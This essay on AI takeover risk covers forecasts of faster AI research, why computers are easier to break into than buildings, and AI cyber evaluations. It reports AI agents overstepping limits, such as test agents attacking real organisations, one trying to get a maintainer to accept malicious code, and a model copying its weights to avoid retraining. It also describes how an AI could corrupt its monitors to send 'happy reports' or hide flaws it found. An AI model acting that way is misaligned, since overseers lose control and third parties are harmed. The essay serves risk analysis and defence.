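Forecasts of a small speed-up in AI research look less plausible given the evidence from 2026. In a METR survey from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 8%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's central estimate is 2 times. The survey asked about something that METR's assessment didn't measure directly, so its forecasts could still turn out right, but the respondents made them before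 the 2026 evidence was available.

The reasons for expecting a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips or good research judgement, have held up better than the numbers. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers could also run out of money for ever larger investments if the economy doesn't grow fast enough to support them. Anthropic thinks today's steep curves are unlikely to flatten, noting that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far. That is a reasonable argument about the near future, but a curve that is about to flatten looks much like one that will keep rising.

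Forecasts often combine how soon AI R&D will be automated with how much that would accelerate AI capabilities. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but says its effect on the pace of AI capabilities is much less understood. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* adds that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release, which can be limited even when a company cooperates, as with METR's redacted report.

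### How much time is left to respond

A human rival usually takes years to become dangerous, and other powers can use those years to prepare. Hitler announced in March 1935 that Germany would rearm, and the war began in September 1939. In the four and a half years between, Britain built a chain of radar stations and put modern fighters into service. The table shows how much calendar time would remain if an AI system went through equally long periods of progress faster. The last column assumes that AI would take 24 months at today's pace to become capable of a takeover, and that governments need nine months to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

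| Pace compared with today | Time for 54 months of progress | Time for 24 months of progress | Time to spare after a nine-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 54 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| 2 times | 27 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 5 months | 4 months too late |
| 10 times | 5 months | 2.4 months | 7 months too late |

At twice today's pace, the same government would lose four fifths of its margin, because it would still need its nine months. Today's pace may also be faster than many plans assume. If METR's central estimate is right, anyone who based a schedule on progress between March 2024 and October 2025 has about half the time they expected.

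A steadily rising pace would be harder to judge than a sudden jump. Suppose progress starts at today's pace and doubles in speed every six months. The 24 months of progress would then take eleven and a half months. After six months, only 36% of it would have happened, and an observer who assumed the average pace so far would continue would expect the rest to take almost eleven more months, rather than the actual five and a half.

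Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the development of capabilities more than the work of making them safe, which includes safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand what is happening. AI can help with some of this work. Anthropic's agents made fast progress on a safety problem, and AI could help officials analyse evidence or draft rules. But new laws and treaties would still require parliamentary debate and agreement between countries. According to Mint, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing for AI research and development to safety in one week in July 2026, although some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

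People already rely on AI to notice problems. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. People could not read many more than that, so any warning sign the automated reviewers missed would probably go unseen for some time.

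The table overstates the danger in one respect. Faster AI research shortens the time an AI system needs to gain skills, but not the time it needs to acquire factories, weapons or a loyal population. Germany's rearmament took years largely because it had to build aircraft and train soldiers, and an AI system that needed the same things would face similar delays. The shortest times in the table apply only to routes to power that depend mainly on skill, such as breaking into existing computers connected to important systems.

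## Why computers are easier to break into than guarded buildings

An AI system that gained skill quickly could use it most directly against computers. Shulman told Patel that computer security is far worse than physical security, but he gave no figures. There are good reasons to believe him, although the most dramatic statistics that seem to prove his claim mostly measure something else.

A burglar has to go to the building, but an attacker can send data to an internet-connected computer from anywhere in the world. This exposes a server in Ohio to criminal gangs and intelligence services around the world, whereas a guard at the same site only has to deal with people who come there.

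Trying to break into a computer also takes very little time. In 2013, researchers showed that a single computer could contact all of the roughly 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older type in under 45 minutes. If one machine in 100,000 has a certain weakness, an attacker who tries a million machines can expect to get into ten. A burglar trying one door a minute for eight hours a day would need almost six years to try a million doors.

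A software vulnerability may be one wrong line among millions, which makes it harder to see than a hole in a wall. An attacker needs only one serious vulnerability that the owner has failed to find. Shulman notes that intelligence agencies keep stocks of "zero-days", vulnerabilities that the software's makers don't yet know about.

Many organisations run the same software, so a single vulnerability can expose all of them. A version of OpenSSL, a free program that many websites use for encryption, came out in March 2012 with a mistake in it. Anyone could send a server a short message, claim that it was long, and get back whatever was stored next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords. Nobody announced the problem, later named Heartbleed, until April 2014, when it affected about half a million websites. The same fix worked for all of them, but each owner had to install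 it.

A bank notices when its gold is missing, but a company may not notice when someone copies its model weights, because it still has them and its service runs as before. Attacks using the Heartbleed bug left no trace in ordinary server logs, so server owners could not tell whether anyone had taken data.

People who break into computers are also harder to catch. *Bank Robbery* (Weisel 2007), a guide for American police, explains why many bank robbers are arrested the same day. Most robberies happen in daylight, many have several witnesses, staff report them very quickly, and cameras sometimes photograph the robber. Someone who attacks over the internet can route the attack through other people's computers in several countries, and the victim may not notice for months. Even if investigators identify the attacker, he may live in a country that won't extradite him.

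### Tools that corrupt what they build

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained how to hide a secret way in that no reader of the source code would find:

1. Change the compiler so that whenever it translates Unix's login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
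2. Change it again so that whenever it translates a new version of the compiler, it adds both of these changes to the result.
3. Translate the altered compiler once, install it, and delete both changes from its source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean. But the installed compiler adds the changes to every later compiler, and every login program it translates accepts the password. Patel recalled that Thompson had given himself access to all Unix machines, but this overstates the lecture, which only described a method. Its lesson was that reading a program's source code is not enough to trust the program if someone may have corrupted the tools that process it.

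In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence attacked SolarWinds, which makes network management software, in a similar way. On the machine where the company built its product, their program replaced one source code file during compilation and then restored the original. Up to 18,000 customers installed the corrupted update, which carried the company's genuine digital signature, and the hackers used it to get into nine US federal agencies. About nine months passed before a security firm, itself a victim, raised the alarm. To steal the same documents on paper, a spy service would have needed to get burglars past the guards of nine agencies. This is better evidence for Shulman's claim than any crime statistic, because the computers and buildings being compared belonged to the same organisations.

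One defence against Thompson's method is to translate the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to translate the same source code again, and check whether the output is identical to the suspect compiler. This works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden changes.

### What the crime figures measure

Bank robbery has become rare in the United States. The FBI counted 1,362 cases in 2023, down from 9,540 in 1992, according to Crime and Justice News' *Bank Robberies See Dramatic Decline Over Past Few Decades*. The Conversation's *Bandits are losing interest in robbing banks* reports that the average haul in 2019 was $4,200. The security firm Pinkerton, citing FBI data, reports that police identified 52% of the perpetrators between 2019 and 2023. The table compares these numbers with those in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which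 covers complaints about internet crime. The last column includes only what the FBI calls cyber threats: data breaches at organisations, ransomware (programs that lock files until the victim pays), other malicious software, networks of hijacked machines, and hijacked phone numbers.

| | Bank robbery | All internet crime | Cyber threats only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases in a year | 1,362 | 1,008,597 | 10,153 |
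| Average loss | $4,200 | $20,699 | $51,000 |
| Total loss | about $6 million | $20.9 billion | $518 million |
| Perpetrators identified | 52% | no figure | no figure |

Cyber threats seem to cost about 90 times as much as bank robbery, and all internet crime about 3,600 times as much. But fraud accounts for 85% of the internet crime losses, and in a typical fraud the victim sends money to a fake investment site from a computer that is working properly.

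That figure is probably too low. The FBI's ransomware losses normally leave out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount. Personal data breaches, which may also start with a break-in, cost another $1.3 billion. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never report the crime.

Totals are also a poor measure of how well each target is protected. The United States has about 72,000 bank branches, so roughly one in 50 is robbed each year. The million internet complaints amount to about one for every 340 Americans, a lower rate. Bank robbers also don't usually test the strongest physical protection. About 85% of bank crime in 2021 took place at the teller's counter, where thieves can get a little cash without going near the vault.

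The chance of being caught is a more useful comparison. If police identify a robber 52% of the time, and each robbery is an independent risk, someone who robs five banks has only a 2.5% chance of remaining unidentified. The FBI gives no such percentage for internet crime, but it reports that its recovery team froze 58% of the money in the 3,900 cases the team took up. In 2011, police recovered roughly 21% of the money stolen from banks, according to FBI figures in Security Magazine (2012). However, the team handles only a small selection of cases, and the money it froze equals about 3% of all reported internet losses.

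Bank robbery is also unusual among physical crimes. American police solved only 13% of burglaries and 12% of thefts in 2022, according to the Council on Criminal Justice (2024). Anyone could break the windows of most houses with a brick, so locks can't be what keeps burglars out. One might object that physical security therefore depends mostly on deterrence, and that computers only look weaker because the police can't reach their attackers.

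The objection is partly right, but Shulman's conclusion still holds. An AI system or a foreign spy is just as hard to stop whether the weakness lies in punishment or in locks. Burglars also face limits unrelated to punishment, since each can be in only one place at a time and carry only so much. And the buildings that matter most in a takeover, such as military headquarters and weapons stores, have armed guards who can physically stop an intruder.

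### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Bybit kept the money in an account that required several people to approve every transfer. The thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the software for approving transfers, and altered the web page that Bybit's staff used. The page showed a routine transfer, but the transaction the staff signed gave the thieves control of the account.

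No ordinary robbery comes close to the Bybit haul, which would have weighed 15 tonnes in hundred-dollar bills. In 2005 a gang in Fortaleza, Brazil, dug a tunnel of about 80 metres into a branch of the central bank and took roughly $70 million. The art stolen from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston in 1990 may be worth $500 million, but thieves can hardly sell such famous paintings. The closest case is the removal of about $1 billion from Iraq's central bank in 2003, but the men who loaded that money onto trucks were acting on Saddam Hussein's orders.

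The FBI blamed North Korea within a week, but a state with nuclear weapons is hard to punish. The theft was also so large in large part because nobody can cancel a cryptocurrency payment. Hackers linked to North Korea tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, but the money had to pass through ordinary banks, which stopped or recovered all but $81 million. Political power is more like a bank transfer in this respect. Even if a forged order reaches an army, officers can question it and their superiors can revoke it.

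### When the safeguards are software too

Bybit's staff approved the theft because they trusted their screens, and people who oversee AI could be deceived the same way. The program that adjusts a model's weights during training runs on a computer, as do the monitors that check what agents do, the permissions that limit them, and any tools that look inside a network for signs of lying. Shulman argues that an AI system that broke into these computers could change the controls without changing what their operators see. Developers would get "happy reports", as he put it to Patel, and go on supplying chips and building robots for a system they no longer control.

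An AI system could take over the servers it already runs on without copying itself elsewhere. It would have reason to hide the takeover, since people can easily find and destroy a large data centre. It would also start with access that an outside hacker has to work for, because developers give agents accounts, let them write code and use them to build the software around future models. An agent could deliberately leave a vulnerability in that software and use it later.

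Several layers of protection help much less if one breach disables them all. Suppose three checks each catch a plot 90% of the time. If they fail independently, about one plot in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose they share a computer system that the plotter has a 5% chance of taking over. The chance of escaping detection rises to just over 5%, about 50 times as high. Adding a fourth check on the same system would barely reduce that chance.

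Human plotters sometimes corrupt their overseers as well. In the 1980s the FBI asked Robert Hanssen, an agent secretly working for Moscow, to help find out who was betraying its sources. Hanssen could mislead the colleagues who read his work, but he couldn't alter what other agents had seen. Likewise, a coup plotter who breaks into an army's computers can read messages and forge orders, but the officers keep their own memories and loyalties. An AI system that took over the training software, however, could change the other AI systems meant to watch it.

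Whether one breach can do so much depends on how developers arrange the controls. They can run a monitor on separate hardware that agents cannot change, keep records that nobody can overwrite, and have people compare a data centre's electricity use with its supposed workload. As with compilers, the second check has to be independent of what it checks. Reliable records also only help if someone looks at them, and nobody did during the attack on Hugging Face.

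### What strong protection would require

The most widely used scale for protecting a model's weights comes from a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

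| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources they might have |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

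For the highest security level, Nevo and colleagues call for completely isolated networks for training and research, special hardware that lets people use a model but never read its weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. A speed limit works because the weights are a large file. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries ten gigabits per second. At one megabyte per second, copying it would take 23 days, which gives the owner time to notice.

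Such limits are harder to apply to a model with many customers. A company that produces ten trillion tokens of text a day sends out about 40 terabytes, as much data as 20 copies of the weights. It would need separate limits for each group of servers and a way to check that the outgoing data is text for customers.

Outsiders can't tell how close the leading laboratories are to SL5. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, their current level is not publicly stated anywhere. Anthropic gave some indication in May 2025, when it announced stronger protection for its models, including early limits on outgoing data. It meant these measures to stop criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company, so the aim was roughly SL3. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026 and is only a first revision. A laboratory could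 have built such defences without a standard, but because the detailed requirements are so new, probably none has met them all.

Protecting the weights also leaves other secrets exposed. A later RAND report covers algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain than the weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An AI system doing research inside a laboratory has to read much of this material.

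More importantly, all five security levels are about preventing theft of the weights. In Shulman's scenario, the AI system can take over the computers around it without moving its weights. Isolated networks would still help, because they would cut the system off from outside accomplices, money and other machines. But a company could secure its weights against foreign spies at SL5 and still give its own agents permission to rewrite the monitoring software.

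Strong computer security exists where someone pays for it. Almost no attacker can reach a machine that has no connection to an outside network, and the attacks that succeeded took great effort. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, although the plant's control computers were not on the internet. It probably arrived on a memory stick, and it showed the operators normal readings while it did the damage. Shulman points out that today's AI systems lack even this protection, because they are already connected to the internet.

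Developers can also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. In later American tests, professional hackers with access to one part of a drone running seL4 could not break into its flight controls. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, and the whole project took around 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. AI that writes proofs might greatly reduce this work.

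A proof of this kind could secure the software that confines a model or records its actions, provided the hardware works as the proof assumes. It could not show that the model would not try to get out, since nobody knows how to write that requirement as a specification for billions of weights. Even with such proofs, a laboratory that keeps its best model on a disconnected network cannot sell access to it over the internet, and its researchers work more slowly than those of a competitor that stays online.

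## How well AI systems attack and defend computers

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built the network to test whether a model could link many steps into a complete attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the test, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

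AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Luck could explain the difference between the versions, because with so few attempts the later one would come out this far ahead almost one time in five even if the two were equally good. A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, adds some evidence of a real improvement, because the first version never finished it and the later one did in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, though AISI later gave its score as 3 of 10.

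Both networks are easier targets than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own.

Like METR, AISI also measures time horizons, but for hacking and at 80% success instead of 50%. It uses 95 narrower tasks, such as finding and using a flaw in a single program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year.

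Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. If its horizon is at least eight hours, it is at least 30 times that of Sonnet 4.5, which came out less than eight months before AISI published these results. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a 30-fold increase would have taken almost two years.

Six long tasks are a small sample, though. AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of all its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, which understates what the newest ones can do. AISI writes in its account of cheating on such tests that its staff read the transcripts by hand to check that cheating had not inflated the scores.

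### A network with no planted way in

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The designers tried to leave no weaknesses in Zero Energy, whereas in The Last Ones they had left some for the model to find. The model began with a connection to the network but no login, and its only instruction was to gain an administrator's control of the research systems.

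AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
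| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Given twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence, which is still high. The cost may matter even more. On RAND's scale of attackers, the lone professional at level SL2 has $10,000 to spend, enough for about 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. That attacker would also need a version of the model without the usual safeguards, which AISI had and the public does not.

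The test was easier than AISI had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than planned. AISI had also switched off one of the built-in Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and used none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. Most importantly, nobody was monitoring it. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a security team time to notice an intruder if the team was on duty at night and at weekends.

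But the result may also understate the danger. AISI expects that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide would improve the models' performance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

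### OpenAI's "Critical" level

Three months earlier, OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra the highest cybersecurity rating in its safety rules, "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* reports that OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, making Astra its first model at that level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only "High".

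Outside tests are broadly consistent with the rating, which matters because a company might exaggerate its model's abilities to impress customers. AISI's researchers said that Zero Energy supported the rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test on real software and hardware in which Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Since Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, the labels may be a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

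OpenAI trains the public version to refuse requests for help with such attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around this training, compared with 59% for Sol. If each such request had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. Both measures are aimed at human attackers and would do little to stop a misaligned model pursuing its own goals, since no user would have to persuade it to attack.

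### When tests reached real people

In July 2026, AISI learned that its own tests could become attacks. It had asked agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag, and it ran the task 122 times with seven models. It let the agents use the internet, because a human attacker could, and disabled some of the safeguards. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. But the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

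In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious incident, an agent running Mythos 5 wrote malicious code and tried to get a real software maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI called this the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

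AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when it saw unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the team contained the incident within about an hour. General network monitoring had detected the transfers, so agents that sent out less data might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around 1 October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that before resuming, AISI restricted internet access, began to monitor runs as they happened, and reconsidered the design of its tests. It ran Zero Energy with internet access turned off.

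Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Including the attack on Hugging Face, two leading developers and a government institute had each failed to contain a hacking test within a few months.

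These agents had orders to attack something, and nobody had set clear limits or enforced them with working barriers. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that AI systems would seek power, and better evidence that they can get opportunities to cause harm. A professional human tester would presumably understand without a written rule that deceiving a stranger was not allowed, and would risk their career by doing it. Some agents acted without that restraint, and the organisations running them had relied on boundaries that failed.

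Newer models may misbehave less often and still do more damage. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, points to independent tests in which Astra exceeded the scope of its task. AISI reported in September that, in a full simulation with OpenAI's safeguards off, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a more skilled model can complete more attacks even if it attempts fewer.

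### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals no longer need to build their own agents. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that uses AI models to test network security. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* explains that a user names a target and a goal in plain language, and the program plans and carries out the rest. According to the FBI, some intruders gained high-level access in under three hours.

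The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that November had more cyberattacks than the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. But he did not say how many of the attacks used AI, and a government's count can also rise because victims report more attacks or officials look harder for them.

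Most attackers still rely on old weaknesses. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and judged 80 nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a genuine account. AI lets attackers check many more organisations for such weaknesses, including those a human criminal would not have bothered with.

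### Finding and repairing flaws

Defenders can use the same skills. In August 2025, DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held the final of a contest in which seven automated systems searched widely used free software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together the systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11.

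Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox in two weeks. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as highly severe. When Anthropic asked the model to turn such flaws into working attacks, it succeeded in only two cases after several hundred attempts. In April, Mozilla said that one new version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. For a while, then, models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which helped defenders, but Astra's results suggest that this did not last.

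Defenders can also turn an attacker's automation against it. The security firm NebuSec built decoy systems that look like valuable company computers but take control of the AI hacking program ARTEX when it examines them. According to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*, the decoys succeeded in 33 of 36 trials, once in 27 seconds. In some trials, one of ARTEX's agents recorded a warning about a dangerous file and another agent opened it anyway. This is a weakness of running many copies in parallel, because one copy's findings do not automatically reach the others. However, NebuSec exploited design faults in one program, and its developers can correct them. After NebuSec put the decoys on the internet, they took control of five attack sessions, but with lower privileges than in the trials.

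After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a fix that does not break anything else, and get every owner to install the fix. AI helps least with installation, and it can make confirming flaws harder. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data, ended the project's rewards for reported flaws after many worthless AI-written reports had taken up his team's time.

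### What happens when both sides search harder

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that AI could favour one side even if it made attackers and defenders equally better at finding flaws. In many kinds of conflict, they expected extra effort on both sides to favour attack when effort is low and defence when it is high. For example, a small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader who adds troops can send them through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, extra invaders achieve much less.

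The same can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender does not, so the expected number of usable flaws is

100 × *q* × (1 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.1, the attacker finds only 9 flaws that the defender has missed, because each side misses most flaws. That number rises to 25 when *q* is 0.5, then falls back to 9 when *q* is 0.9, because the defender has repaired nearly everything the attacker finds. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and help the defender after that.

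Nine flaws may still be far too many, because an attacker often needs only one. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is over 99.99% at *q* = 0.9, and still 63% at *q* = 0.99. In that sense, the defender wins only when the search is almost complete. The example also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but programmers keep adding code with new ones.

The assumption of instant repair matters more. Suppose that when the attack comes, only a share *s* of computers have installed any given fix. The attacker can still use a flaw that both sides found on all the other computers. The average number of usable flaws per computer is then

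100 × *q* × (1 − *s* × *q*).

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | All computers have the fixes | 80% have them | 50% have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

The number of usable flaws peaks when *q* equals 1/(2*s*). If 80% of computers have the fixes, the peak comes at *q* = 0.625, and the attacker can still use 20 flaws on the average computer even if both sides find every flaw. If half of the computers or fewer have the fixes, the number never falls as *q* rises. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. On a computer without the fixes, they could then use every flaw either side had found, which is 19 instead of 10 at *q* = 0.1.

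Organisations are slow to repair known flaws. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and 59 days later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the known flaws it examined in devices that connect company networks to the internet, and that the median repair took 32 days. If 54% is a fair guide to *s*, defenders would begin to benefit from better searching only after both sides could find about 93% of all flaws.

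The NCSC now advises organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems they cannot repair. A hospital or a power company may be unable to follow this advice because it cannot stop its machines at short notice or because the maker no longer supplies fixes. Changes to encryption will take even longer. LBC reports that the US National Security Agency has warned that recent discoveries by leading AI companies threaten systems that protect sensitive information. The head of the NCSC said organisations should aim to complete the move to stronger encryption by January 2031.

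AI could shorten some of these delays by testing fixes and installing them automatically. But installing fixes without human approval removes a check, and the SolarWinds hackers got in through an update that customers trusted.

### Who gets the better model first

Attackers and defenders may not be equally good at finding flaws. In a system with 100 flaws, an attacker that finds 50% is left with only 5 to exploit if the defender finds 90% and repairs them instantly. If the attacker finds 90% and the defender 50%, the attacker is left with 45. A developer can therefore help defenders by giving them a new model months before it becomes widely available.

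That head start is shrinking. According to AISI, models whose weights anyone can download trail the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. Haigh expects downloadable models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, so defenders have to find and repair the flaws before then. A few months are enough to fix a browser that updates itself, but not to replace the control systems of a power grid.

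Early access to a model helps defenders much less when the model itself is the attacker. In an AI takeover, the company under attack might have used copies of the attacking model to search its own software. Suppose the model finds 90 of the 100 flaws, reports 80 and hides 10 to use later. After repairing the 80, the company would believe it was safer, but it would be safer only against attackers other than its own model. Another copy of the model might also leave out the hidden 10, whereas an unrelated model that found each flaw with probability 0.9 would find 9 of them on average.

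## Copying onto machines without permission

A developer that stops trusting a model can shut down only the copies on its own servers. An AI system that can break into computers might therefore install itself on one the developer doesn't control. Researchers call this self-replication when no human helps. A human plotter can hide abroad but cannot leave a copy of himself there to carry on if the police catch him.

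### Whether models try

A model that could copy itself might never try. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to self-replicate, but models have tried in experiments designed to elicit such attempts. In 2024, Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model took the opportunity to copy its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group.

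*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in simulated workplaces without telling them to replicate, and found that the risk was widespread but depended heavily on the situation. More than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of servers and were under pressure to keep things running. But system administrators routinely start extra copies of a busy program, so some of these models may have been overdoing the job rather than trying to escape.

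People can also tell a model to copy itself. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its refusals and instruct it to spread, much as criminals already release computer worms. The main obstacle is then whether the model is able to do it.

### The stages of replication

To replicate, an AI system has to get access to a suitable machine, move its weights there and start a working copy. For the process to continue, the new copy has to do the same.

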